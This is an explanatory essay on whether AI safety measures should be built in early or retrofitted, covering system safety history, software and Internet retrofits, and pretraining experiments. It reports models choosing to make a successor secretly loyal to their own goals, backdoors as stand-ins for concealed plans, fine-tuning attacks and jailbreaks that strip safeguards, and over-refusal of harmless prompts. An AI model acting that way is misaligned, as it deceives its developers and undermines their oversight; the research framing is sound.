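# Building safety in early rather than retrofitting it in AI research

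## The argument of Hendrycks and Mazeika

Building safety in early means dealing with a system's hazards, its potential sources of harm, while the basic design can still change. Retrofitting means adding a safety feature after the designers have made their main decisions. The preference for early work comes from system safety, a discipline in which engineers look for hazards in a whole system from the concept stage on and design them out or control them. The discipline grew out of missile and aircraft programmes in the middle of the twentieth century. In the 2020s some machine learning researchers applied the idea to artificial intelligence and also used it as advice about which research to do now for AI systems that nobody has built yet.

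Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) give that advice in a single paragraph of *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. Dan Hendrycks was then at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mantas Mazeika at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Both now work at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit. Hendrycks is its executive director (World Economic Forum, *Dan Hendrycks*). CAIS (2026) announced in June that the European Commission had appointed Mazeika to the scientific panel that advises EU and national authorities on general-purpose AI.

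The "x-risk" in the title is existential risk, which could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote for empirical researchers, who train models and measure what they do, and offered them a way to judge whether a piece of research makes such an outcome less likely. Their main worry is "strong AI", which they use as a synonym for human-level AI. Nobody had such a system in 2022, so in the middle part of the paper they discuss how to make a system safer before it exists. They compare this to saving for retirement, which people do decades ahead without knowing the details of the future. They argue that researchers can likewise improve the field's understanding and its safety culture, raise the cost of attacks, prepare tools and ideas for a crisis, and build in safety early, which they cover in six sentences.

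### The claims taken apart

Hendrycks and Mazeika begin their six-sentence passage with the Internet, which they consider far less secure than it could have been because its early designers left security out. They then make four claims, which support one another less closely than they appear to on a quick reading.

The only number in Hendrycks and Mazeika's argument is an estimate that about 75% of safety-critical decisions are made early in a system's development, which they take from a 1984 report on aircraft acquisition for the US Department of Defense. The estimate counts decisions and doesn't measure the cost of changing them later.

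Hendrycks and Mazeika infer from the 75% figure that early safety work can have founder effects. The term comes from population genetics, where the genes of a few settlers shape all their descendants. Here it means the lasting influence of early choices on everything later built on them. The inference also needs the premise that early decisions are hard to reverse. If a team could easily change any decision in the last month of a project, it would hardly matter that three quarters of them were made in the first year.

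The other two claims supply that premise. The first is that some safety features are infeasible to add late, so developers deploy without them. The second is that other features can be added late, but cost more than if they had been added early. Hendrycks and Mazeika do not say how much more, and they cite no source for this second claim in the paragraph.

How much more effort a late fix takes matters a good deal, because early work also takes effort and some of it goes to hazards that never appear. Suppose an early fix takes 1 unit of effort, a late one takes *r* units, and *p* is the probability that the system will need the fix at all. Fixing early always takes 1 unit, while waiting takes *pr* units on average, so early work takes less effort on average whenever *p* is greater than 1/*r*. If *r* is 2, early work saves effort only when the hazard is more likely than not; if *r* is 50, any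 probability above 2% is enough. This calculation leaves out any harm that occurs while the system runs without the fix, which would favour early work. A feature that nobody can add late is the limiting case, where *r* is infinite.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also care about cost because the people who direct a future AI project will weigh each safety feature against its price, and may well drop the expensive ones. Hendrycks and Mazeika say in an appendix that retrofitting makes safety mechanisms both more costly and less likely to be included at all. A high cost ratio can therefore result in a system without the feature.

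### Why waiting might cost more

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) had given the reasoning at greater length a year earlier in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a research agenda for machine learning (ML). They argue that engineers who turn to safety late find unsafe choices already embedded deep in the system. Later parts rely on earlier ones, so undoing an early choice means reworking the parts that depend on it, even if the choice would have been trivial to change in the first week.

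Hendrycks and Mazeika also argue that a safety method has to survive for some time while people look for faults in it, as well as pass expert review. Their example is the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879. It passed peer review, and mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found the flaw in 1890. A correct proof arrived only in 1976. Experts missed an error in a short proof for eleven years, so a safety method for neural networks, which usually comes with no proof, presumably needs years of attempts to break it.

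The example is a little slanted, because a single careful reader exposed Kempe's error and could in principle have done so in 1880. Still, it takes time for a careful reader to come along, and there is almost no time when a method appears a month before deployment.

Research also has to happen in order. Somebody has to notice a problem, state it clearly and find a way to measure it before anyone can compare solutions, and testing the first solutions often shows that the original statement of the problem was wrong. Each stage needs the results of the one before, so adding money and people late can't speed up the process much. Hendrycks and Mazeika use this point against researchers who try to work out a completely safe design for strong AI on paper. They write that such work attempts to "swerve towards safety at the end", whereas experimental work steers a little at a time. They also think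 it encourages retrofitting, since other people will meanwhile be building the actual systems without that design.

Hendrycks and colleagues also expect companies in a race to take fewer shortcuts on safety if a cheap, tested method is already available. Regulators, too, can demand more when a solution already exists. In comments on the 2021 agenda in the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks added that a larger research community would lower the cost of safety methods and make developers more willing to adopt them. Hendrycks set an ambitious target of having over a third of all machine learning researchers work on safety problems.

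### The authors' own example

Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate each part of their paper with anomaly detection, also known as out-of-distribution detection. An anomaly detector flags inputs or behaviour unlike those in a model's training. For example, an image classifier trained only on animals will still label a photograph of a gearbox as some animal, perhaps confidently. A detector assigns the photograph an anomaly score, and if the score passes a threshold, the system can alert a human or fall back on a cautious default. For advanced AI, Hendrycks and Mazeika hope detectors can also catch anomalies such as new methods of misuse or goals that the developers never intended.

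Hendrycks and Mazeika use anomaly detection to explain how early work pays off. Researchers began working on it for deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, several years before 2022, so the techniques are more mature than they would otherwise have been. A more mature technique gives future developers more benefit for the same cost. When a crisis comes and governments want rules quickly, detectors might also be simple and reliable enough to write into regulation.

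Hendrycks and Mazeika count Outlier Exposure, a method they published with Thomas Dietterich in 2019, as research that reduces the resources a safety feature requires. The three researchers showed a detector a varied collection of real outliers during training and found that it became much better at spotting kinds of anomaly it had never seen. They found the same effect across different detectors, datasets and domains. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe the method as simple, intuitive and light on resources, and a developer who wants a detector ten years from now will not have to invent it.

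Hendrycks and Mazeika draw their example from a field they helped to create (the World Economic Forum credits Hendrycks with its main baseline method), and they assert the comparison with a world in which nobody started early without measuring it. The techniques were also still weak. Hendrycks and colleagues reported in 2021 that detectors for large-scale images could not reliably recognise unfamiliar random noise as anomalous. In a companion post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hendrycks judged progress even slower than in adversarial robustness, the effort to make models withstand inputs designed to fool them. The post also lists an objection in principle, that a detector only reveals a hazard without removing it, and that a warning about a rogue system may come too late to stop it.

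One observation in the same post does support starting early. Better models are somewhat better at anomaly detection, but Hendrycks estimates that even a model with perfect accuracy on its ordinary task would not come close to solving the problem. If general progress were enough to solve it, researchers could have waited instead of working on detection directly.

### Three meanings of "early"

Hendrycks notes that most research on anomaly detection takes a fixed model and tries to extract better anomaly scores from it. An aircraft engineer would call that a retrofit, since it adds a detector to a finished model. Yet Hendrycks and Mazeika present this research as an attempt to build in safety early. Both descriptions are fair, because "early" has three different meanings here.

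For an engineer, "early" means early in the design of one system. A large project passes a concept freeze, after which the team no longer intends to change the basic concept, and later a design freeze, which also fixes the details. A safety feature is early if it is added before these freezes, and only the people designing that system can add it then.

For language models, "early" can also mean early in training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict very large amounts of text and picks up most of its knowledge. In the later stages, called post-training, developers shape how the model behaves, for instance by reinforcing the answers people prefer and teaching it to refuse harmful requests. Removing dangerous material from the pretraining text is therefore an early safety measure, while adding refusals afterwards is a late one. Hendrycks and Mazeika mention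 both stages only in passing and never discuss when in training a safety measure should be added.

When Hendrycks and Mazeika argue for building safety in early, they mostly mean early in a field, before the systems of concern exist. Researchers at that point can only study what the two call microcosms, which are present-day problems that share important features with the expected ones. One example is trojans, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model and that only a secret trigger sets off. They stand in for a future system that conceals its plans until it can act on them. Even this kind of research can start too soon. In the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks recalled needing about a year to get reoriented after GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and thought that a research agenda written sooner would have been far more confused.

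Safety work can easily be early in one of these senses and late in another. A company can decide on the first day of planning a model to rely on refusals for safety, but train the model to refuse only late in the process. A university group can publish a detector ten years before anyone needs it, and developers may then add it to a finished model in the final week.

The 75% figure is about the design of single systems, but the advice is for researchers, most of whom will never help design strong AI. One way to apply the figure to them is to treat all of deep learning as one long development programme that eventually produces strong AI. Today's research would then be the concept stage, and today's algorithms, benchmarks and habits would be the early choices that shape the final product. Hendrycks and Mazeika come close to this view when they say that some current algorithms scale well and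 may become part of long-term systems, though they concede that a paradigm change would diminish much of the intellectual benefit. An estimate about aircraft can't show whether this view is right. The arguments from years of testing and from successive stages apply to researchers directly, and would hold even if the 75% figure were wrong.

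## Evidence from aircraft, software and the Internet

### How system safety began

Engineers called for safety to be designed into aircraft well before the term "system safety" existed. In 1946 William Stieglitz, who worked for the aircraft maker Fairchild, told a meeting of aeronautical engineers that safety "must be designed and built into airplanes", according to the Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000). But manufacturers mostly continued with what engineers called "fly-fix-fly", in which they built an aircraft, flew it, and fixed the cause of a crash after it happened.

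Ballistic missiles made the consequences of that habit far worse. Nancy Leveson's *An Introduction to System Safety* describes how each engineer on the Atlas and Titan missiles of the 1950s was responsible for the reliability of one component and nobody was responsible for the safety of the whole, so faults in how the components worked together went unnoticed. Within 18 months of the 71 Atlas F missiles becoming operational, four blew up in their silos during testing. The Air Force was used to blaming accidents on pilots, but missiles had none, and investigators traced a large share of the early losses to design, operations and management. Jones's *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of System Safety* (1987) reports that five silos and at least five lives were lost in testing the first ballistic missile systems.

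In April 1962 the Air Force published a safety specification for ballistic missiles as whole systems, and that autumn the director of the Minuteman missile programme required the contractor to deliver system safety. This made Minuteman the first weapon with a formal system safety programme. The Department of Defense extended the requirement to all the armed services in 1969.

Leveson, who teaches aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, points out that nuclear power and commercial aviation pursued safety by changing their designs slowly and learning from experience. Missile engineers, by contrast, were building complicated new machines with little chance to test them, so they had to look for hazards on paper. Strong AI, as Hendrycks and Mazeika describe it, resembles the missiles in this respect, since nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe afterwards. The Atlas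 explosions are good evidence that somebody should have been looking for hazards in the whole system. They are weaker evidence about when that work should have begun, because some of the causes lay in operations and management and had little to do with the concept stage.

### Removing a hazard or guarding against it

The 1962 specification ranked four ways of dealing with a hazard. Designers should first minimise it in the design, then add safety devices, then warning devices, and only then rely on special procedures. Each step down the list requires more to go right at the moment of danger. A safety device has to work, somebody has to notice a warning, and a frightened person has to remember a procedure correctly.

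Jones repeats an example from the CH-47D, a transport helicopter that carries loads slung underneath. Designers had replaced its single hook with three to hold the load better. A safety engineer then realised that if one hook stuck while the other two opened, the crew would probably lose control, and the cables might hit the rotor blades. The team redesigned the hooks so that all of them opened or none did. They could have fitted a warning light for a stuck hook instead, but it would have come on at about the moment the helicopter became uncontrollable.

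*Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts* (Fleming and Leveson, 2015) argues that safety has a reputation for being expensive because engineers address it too late. Once the basic design is final, they can only add duplicate parts or excessive margins, which increase cost and weight.

Fleming and Leveson also admit that early hazard analysis is often poor, because there is so little design to analyse at the concept stage. One early analysis of a planned US air traffic system gave "Human error" as the cause of a hazard, which would be true of almost any system with people in it. They developed a method that identifies who controls what, and with what information. When they applied it to the same system, they found that air traffic controllers' duty to keep aircraft on their assigned trajectories could conflict with the duty to keep those aircraft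 apart. From this they derived a rule that separation takes precedence in every procedure and display. They were comparing their own method with an older one, and a more specific list of hazards doesn't guarantee fewer accidents. But the comparison suggests that a team can start early and still gain little if it lacks the tools to see the hazards.

### Where the 75% figure comes from

The 75% figure comes from *System Safety in Aircraft Acquisition*, a 1984 report that F. R. Frola and C. O. Miller wrote for the Logistics Management Institute in Washington. Later sources give different figures. Fleming and Leveson cite the report for 70–80% in their text and for 80% in a diagram. Their slides for *Integrating Systems Safety into Systems Engineering during Concept Development* (2015) repeat the diagram's 80%. Leveson gives 70–90% without a source, and her range covers defining the requirements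 and designing the architecture as well as developing the concept.

None of these works explains how anyone arrived at the number. The 1984 report is hard to find, and its method remains unclear. Fleming and Leveson describe the share as "estimated in the defense community", which sounds more like a professional rule of thumb than a count. The curves in their diagram, which show the cost of design changes rising as a project goes on, come from a 2008 magazine article about building information modelling for civil engineers. Leveson (2012), in *Engineering a Safer World*, names Miller among the engineers who created system safety, so the estimate comes from an expert with a stake in the field.

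Frola and Miller's report also contained evidence on the costs and benefits of system safety, and the Air Force handbook draws on it. The Navy's F-4 fighter had no formal system safety programme, while the airframe of the later F-14 did. Through 1981 the F-4 had 9.52 accidents from material failure per 100,000 flying hours and the F-14 had 5.77, about 39% fewer. The Air Force Safety Agency warns that the comparison proves little, because the two aircraft also differed in their technology, contractors and operating conditions. The contractor's part of the F-14 safety programme cost about $5 million over ten years, less than a third of the price of one aircraft. Even with this programme, the F-14 needed 66 safety changes between 1973 and 1982, at a cost of at least $110 million.

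Even an exact count of decisions would be a poor measure of risk. Suppose designers make 75 safety decisions early and 25 late. If each early decision carries one unit of risk and each late one carries five, the early decisions account for 75 of the 200 units, or less than 40%. There is also no natural way to count decisions. Choosing a liquid fuel for a missile could be one decision or a dozen, depending on who writes the list.

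NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander because its software misread the state of the landing legs, treated the spacecraft as already on the ground, and shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. Every component had worked as specified. Leveson notes that engineers could have changed the software to prevent the shutdown command if they had known of this scenario. They could presumably have done so even late in the project, so the obstacle was that they did not know about the hazard.

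### Two drone programmes

In *Relative impact of early versus late design decisions in systems development*, Tan, Otto and Wood (2017) tried to replace rules of thumb with data from the two main drone programmes at one aerospace company, covering seven years. They counted 58 misses against 211 system-level requirements, such as how far the aircraft should fly. Some requirements were missed more than once. The endurance target, for example, changed at every design review and again after the final flight test. In one typical case, an avionics module overheated in a test, and the engineers proposed moving an air scoop to cool it.

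For each miss, the researchers worked backwards through design reports, change requests and failure records to the activity where someone made the wrong decision. They confirmed the causes in workshops with eight engineers and two managers. Two engineers from the projects then repeated the classification and agreed well. The researchers also counted how many activities the company had to redo to correct each mistake, and how many it would have redone if someone had spotted it at once.

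More than half of the misses, 32 of 58, began before concept freeze. The company caught only eight misses in that phase, then seven more before design freeze, 19 in testing and 24 in service. When a concept-phase mistake was found late, correcting it took on average 13 times as many activities as correcting it immediately.

The table below shows each phase's share of the programme's expected cost, calculated from these numbers. If every activity costs one unit, a phase with *n* activities costs *n* × (1 + *pm*), where *p* is the share of activities that contained a defect and *m* is the rework multiplier. The concept phase therefore costs 17 × (1 + 0.59 × 13), or about 147 of the total 438 units.

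| Phase | Planned activities | Share of planned activities | Activities with a defect | Rework multiplier | Share of expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before concept freeze | 17 | 13% | 59% | 13.0 | 33.5% |
| Concept freeze to design freeze | 75 | 56% | 28% | 7.4 | 52.7% |
| Design freeze to production | 27 | 20% | 22% | 2.9 | 10.1% |
| After production go-ahead | 16 | 12% | 0% | 1.0 | 3.7% |

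Tan and colleagues conclude that decisions before design freeze determine 86% of the expected cost, which they take as support for the old rule that design determines 80% of the cost. But 68% of the planned activities take place before design freeze, which makes the 86% less striking. The 86% also depends on multipliers that the paper reports inconsistently. The main text gives 2.9 for the phase between the two freezes and 15.1 for the phase after design freeze, and with those values the 86% would drop to about 68%.

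The result for the concept phase is more robust. That phase makes up 13% of the planned activities but about a third of the expected cost under either set of multipliers. Consequences are therefore concentrated near the start of a project, though this evidence comes from one company and a phase with only 17 activities.

The same phase also had the most mistakes. Ten of its 17 activities, or 59%, contained a decision that later proved wrong, about twice the rate of the next phase. Most of these mistakes were made in setting requirements, when engineers had to guess what each subsystem would be able to do and how the subsystems would affect one another. At least 13 of the 211 requirements came into question only when final flight tests began. Early safety decisions can go wrong in the same way, so a team that makes one should also test it early. Tan and colleagues suggest building prototypes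 and modelling several concepts before the freeze.

Concept-phase mistakes found in service took less rework than those found in testing, because the company usually did not correct them. Instead, it revised the requirement, accepted the shortfall and changed how people operated the drone. This supports Hendrycks and Mazeika's worry that developers will leave out a safety feature if it is expensive to add late. A cost ratio that includes such cases understates what a proper late fix would have cost.

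However, the study measures cost, and a missed requirement does not necessarily endanger anyone. Among the ten well-known engineering failures that open the paper, the early mistakes mostly cost money, and most of the frightening ones came later. The paper traces six failures to decisions before design freeze, including late deliveries of the F-22 fighter, mismatched wiring in the Airbus A380 and a military transport with too little range. It traces the other four to later decisions: fires in the Boeing 787's batteries, a New York skyscraper that could not withstand strong winds, a submarine too heavy to surface and a destroyer that lost power. This small set of cases was picked from press reports, so the split means little as a statistic.

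### Does the pattern hold for software?

Estimates of the cost ratio between late and early fixes vary widely. Tan and colleagues cite a NASA finding that a defect found in operation costs 50 times as much as one found in the early concept phase. They also cite a case at the office equipment maker Ricoh, where a fix would have cost $35 during design and $690,000 in the field, a ratio of nearly 20,000. Much of this expense is physical, because a manufacturer has to change its tooling and then repair every machine it has sold.

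The software engineer Barry Boehm found that the cost of fixing mistakes also rises steeply over time in software, even though software has no tooling and a corrected program costs almost nothing to copy. Tan and colleagues cite his work for the claim that a defect costs 10 times as much to fix in operation as early in coding, and 50 times as much if the mistake was made at the concept stage. In a widely cited list from 2001, Boehm and Victor Basili wrote that fixing a problem after delivery often costs 100 times as much as fixing it early, but closer to 5 times as much in small, non-critical systems. They added that a good architecture can lower the ratio even in large systems, by confining each fix to a small part of the program.

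In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Tim Menzies and colleagues (2016) tested the general belief that defects take much longer to fix if they survive into later phases of a project. They analysed 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, whose teams all used a method that requires developers to log the time they spend on each defect. They found no consistent or substantial increase in the time needed to fix later defects. They suggest that the effect may be a relic of older ways of working, and that it now appears only in certain kinds of project.

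The result seriously challenges the idea that a high cost ratio is a law of engineering. If the ratio were near 1, it would make sense to delay almost any fix that might never be needed. However, the teams in the sample were unusually disciplined, and their methods may have caught the worst mistakes before other work depended on them. Logs of repair time also omit any flaw that a team left unfixed, as the drone company often did, and any harm a defect caused before it was fixed.

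Boehm and Menzies can both be right if the ratio of late to early repair effort depends on how much of the system relies on the faulty decision. A wrong formula in one function takes an hour to correct at any point in the project, but a wrong assumption about whom the system can trust may affect every part of it, and so take longer to correct as more is built.

### Securing the Internet's routes

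The designers of Internet routing made a similar assumption. The Internet's tens of thousands of separate networks exchange routing information through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which Kirk Lougheed and Yakov Rekhter first sketched on napkins in 1989. A network announces the blocks of addresses to which it can deliver traffic. Its neighbours pass the announcement on, and soon routers around the world use it to direct traffic. Lougheed and Rekhter included no way to check that a network has any right to the addresses it announces.

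In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube within Pakistan by announcing some of YouTube's addresses as its own. Its upstream provider passed the announcement on to the rest of the world, and many users could not reach YouTube for about two hours.

Engineers had been proposing remedies since the 1990s, and in 2012 they published standards for one called the Resource Public Key Infrastructure. The holder of a block of addresses signs a statement naming the network allowed to announce it, and other networks can then reject conflicting announcements. In May 2024, 35 years after the routing protocol was first sketched, such statements covered more than half of the routes in the main routing table for the first time. Weak incentives partly explain the slow adoption, since signing a statement protects a network only if others check it.

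This retrofit is also incomplete because it verifies which network a route starts from but not the path in between, so an attacker can still falsely claim a direct connection to the rightful network. A 2017 standard, BGPsec, also covers the path, but it gives full protection only if every network on the path adopts it, and hardly any have. Routing therefore supports both of Hendrycks and Mazeika's claims about late fixes, since verifying the origin was slow and expensive to add and verifying the path has so far proved impractical.

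Other retrofits have gone much better. The early web had no encryption either, but browsers now load the great majority of pages over encrypted connections. A website and a browser can start encrypting without waiting for anyone else, and their users benefit immediately. The number of parties that have to coordinate seems to affect how well a retrofit goes at least as much as the system's age does.

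The original designers' choices can also be defended. In a 1988 paper on the Internet's design philosophy, David Clark listed its architects' goals, which included surviving the loss of parts of the network, supporting many kinds of network and making it easy to attach a new computer. Security was not on the list. Routers in 1989 would have struggled to verify signatures on every route, and no institution was ready to certify who held which addresses. A protocol that required both might have lost out to a simpler, equally insecure rival, and its safety features would then have protected hardly anyone.

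That is a good defence of leaving out cryptography, but a weaker one of leaving out simpler precautions. A provider could always have checked its customers' announcements against a list of the addresses they held, and Pakistan Telecom's provider evidently did not do so in 2008. Operators could have made this check a condition of connecting when the Internet had few networks and many of the people running them knew one another. Persuading tens of thousands of companies to adopt it later was much harder.

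## Experiments on adding safety during or after pretraining

Researchers can come close to a controlled test of how the timing of a safety measure affects a language model. Ideally, they would train two copies of a model on the same text with the same amount of computing, change only when the safety measure begins, and give both copies the same post-training. After comparing the copies, they would train both on something unrelated and compare them again, because later training can weaken a safeguard added to a finished model. They would also repeat the experiment several times to rule out chance, and run it on models as large as the ones companies sell.

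The main experiments so far all have limitations, often because starting a safety measure earlier also gives the model more safety material. If that model turns out safer, it is hard to tell whether the timing or the amount of material explains why.

An early comparison in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) had this problem. The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) on 3.32 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). An automatic scorer rated each sentence, for instance on whether it was offensive or revealed personal information, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" label in front of it. The model still learned from the bad sentences, but a user could ask for the good kind by starting with the "good" label. The researchers used these labels throughout training for some models,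 and only in the last half or the last tenth for others.

Using labels throughout pretraining gave the best results. On leaking personal information (lower is better), the models scored 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels in the last half and 0.0023 with labels in the last tenth. The labels reduced performance slightly on language tasks and somewhat more on writing code. All the models read the same text and used about the same amount of computing, so the comparison meets much of the ideal. But the last-tenth model saw only a tenth as many labels, and Korbak and colleagues link the benefit to the amount of feedback.

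### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

The strongest evidence for acting early concerns a model's knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. They compared the filtered models with one trained on unfiltered text, both before and after circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics.

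Before any further training, the early and late measures worked about equally well, though circuit breaking was slightly better on multiple-choice questions about the hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them, which means training them a little more on selected text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on the kind of text removed from their training data, more than ten times what the post-training safeguards withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the hazardous biology. The researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology.

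This did not test timing, because it compared two different measures. Filtering can't really be done later, though. To remove a document's influence by filtering after a model has learned from it, a developer has to repeat the pretraining run. O'Brien and colleagues spent less than 1% of their training computation on filtering, so filtering late would take over 100 times as much computation as filtering early. At that ratio, even a 1% chance of needing the filter justifies running it. The calculation leaves out staff time and any useful biology the filter removes, but it is the closest these experiments come to supporting Hendrycks and Mazeika's claim that some features are infeasible to add late.

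A filtered model can regain the missing knowledge from documents supplied to it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a paper's abstract containing the answer, the filtered models answered well, and a model with a search tool could find such an abstract itself. Circuit breaking did block this route, so filtering and circuit breaking worked best together. Neither measure, nor the two combined, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the document. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could use the same weakness to give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive biology.

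Filtering also seems to work better for some hazards than others. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites emerging evidence that models can robustly lack knowledge of complex scientific fields, but not simpler tendencies such as toxicity. A model needs a lot of specialised text to learn virology, but it can presumably learn toxicity from many kinds of text.

### Teaching behaviour early

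Removing bad examples can backfire when the aim is to shape a model's behaviour. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) and rewrote moderately harmful passages to explain the harm. They turned the worst passages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and then into moral lessons. They also inserted a warning tag throughout harmful text so that a search procedure could later steer the model away from continuations likely to produce the tag.

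The comparison model was the same size but had ordinary pretraining. After the same kind of safety post-training, both models refused nearly all harmful requests. Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems and tried the harmful requests again. The table shows how often the requests succeeded with each successive change to the pretraining text.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded after mathematics training |
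|---|---|
| Unaltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| With warning tags added | about 8% |

The model trained only on the safest text did worst. Maini and colleagues suggest that it had not learned how to respond to harmful material because it had never encountered any. A developer who follows the advice to start early but uses a crude filter might therefore end up with a less safe model.

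SafeLM matched the ordinary model on standard tests of ability, but its effect on helpfulness is less clear. Maini and colleagues found no increase in needless refusals. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) later found that SafeLM refused 33% of harmless prompts, about twice the rate of their own models.

Maini and colleagues also tested adding the warning tags only in post-training. After the mathematics training, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 8% when the tags were in pretraining. But the model tagged only in post-training had ordinary pretraining, apparently without the rewritten text and moral lessons, and it saw far fewer tags. The comparison therefore supports the whole package of early measures better than it supports early timing.

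In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether models learn bad behaviour from what people write about AI. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text from which they had filtered most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, which showed AI systems behaving well in one model's data and badly in the other's. They tested the models on thousands of two-choice scenarios. In one, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals.

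The ordinary model picked the bad option 45% of the time, and filtering reduced this to 31%. Documents about well-behaved AI reduced it to 9%, while documents about badly behaved AI raised it to 51%. Some of the drop could be because the researchers had written documents to match these questions. But on a second set of questions with no matching documents, the documents about well-behaved AI still reduced the rate from 40% to 6%. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model picked the bad option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI.

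That gap probably overstates the benefit of adding safety during pretraining. The safety examples in post-training mostly dealt with misuse, such as toxic or dangerous requests, while the scenarios were about deception and power-seeking. An ordinary developer who cared about those problems would put examples of them in post-training too.

Tice and colleagues also tried adding the good examples late, and the results favour early timing only weakly. With the examples spread throughout, the post-trained model chose badly 13.2% of the time. With examples only in an extra stage, the last 1% of training before post-training, it chose badly 15.2% of the time, although it had seen about a tenth as many. The late model also kept more of its general ability, averaging 47% on seven tests, against 45% for the early model and 49% for the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues could train each model only once,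 so differences of two points may be due to chance.

### Changing only the timing

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the materials from SafeLM and varied when they introduced them. Their models, again with 1.7 billion parameters, began training on rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons at the start of pretraining, after 20% of the 600 billion tokens, after 60%, or never. Until then, each model trained only on text already rated safe.

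The best starting point depended on how the model generated text. With ordinary text generation, the models that started at 20% or 60% were generally the safest, and the 20% start held up best after mathematics training. Starting from the beginning was best with the search procedure that avoids the warning tag. An early start did not reduce general ability, as the earliest start had an average score of 37.2%, compared with 35.6% for the start at 60%.

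In this experiment too, models that started safety training later saw less safety material, but the model that saw the most was not consistently the safest, so quantity alone can't explain the results. A bigger gap is that Sam and colleagues never tested the usual order, in which a model trains on the unfiltered web first and on safety material afterwards. Even the models that started late spent their first phase on text rated safe.

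*Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) controlled for the amount of data by giving two copies of a partly trained one-billion-parameter model the same two blocks of 500 million tokens in opposite orders. One block was web text. The other contained harmful requests with unsafe draft answers and criticism of those answers. Both copies then went through the same post-training, which taught them to refuse harmful requests, followed by a round of helpfulness training, which undid some of the refusals.

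Although both copies were trained on identical material, the one trained on the safety block last kept more of its refusals. Its refusal rate fell by 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 percentage points on three tests, compared with 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 points for the copy trained on it first. The result held over three repetitions. In a related comparison with a model trained only on web text, however, the protection shrank from 9.1 points to about 0.5 as the safety block went from 1% to about 0.01% of the preceding training. The protected model also refused more harmless requests and lost about a point of general ability.

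Minder and colleagues came closest to the ideal test. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens and inserted short comments into about a tenth of the documents. In each comment, an imagined assistant judged the text against a written set of values. They trained one model with the comments throughout pretraining and another with the comments only in the final stage of pretraining. Both models had the same training tokens and post-training.

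On moral dilemmas that neither model had trained for, the early model favoured the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the late one. It also scored 14 points higher on the harder questions about the written values. But the late model resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, at least as well. Raising the share of safety examples in post-training to as much as 60% made jailbreaks harder but barely changed the results on values.

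Further training on chemistry texts also affected values and jailbreak resistance differently. The model given safety training early kept its lead on values, but every version became much easier to jailbreak, with the success rate on one test rising from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in old safety examples, one for every 20 chemistry texts, brought the rate back to about 2%.

These results are consistent with each other if refusal is a fairly narrow behavior that recent training examples reinforce, while a model's priorities depend on training text from many different contexts. That would explain why Lu and colleagues, who measured refusals, found an advantage in putting safety training last. This explanation is still a guess, and Minder and colleagues measured values by the probability a model assigned to each answer, which may not match how it would act on a real task.

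### The case for post-training

Developers can revise a model's behavior with far less compute in post-training than in pretraining. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 chip-hours on advanced AI processors for each pretraining run, for a model well behind the leading ones. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a model of the same size on 305 million tokens in 17 hours on two chips, or 34 chip-hours. They were attacking the model, but fine-tuning it for safety on the same amount of text should take about as long. A developer could attempt several hundred such revisions with the compute needed for one pretraining run.

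This matters because first attempts are often wrong, as they were in the drone programmes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments with pretraining data as expensive, error prone and slow to give feedback. A company that discovers a new form of misuse can add examples of it to post-training within days. Repeating the pretraining run instead would leave users exposed until it finished.

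Post-training is also effective against ordinary harmful requests. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that three publicly released models with 8 to 9 billion parameters already refused almost everything harmful in its tests. Later training does not always undo safety training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that its effects persisted in AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, after they were further trained for helpfulness.

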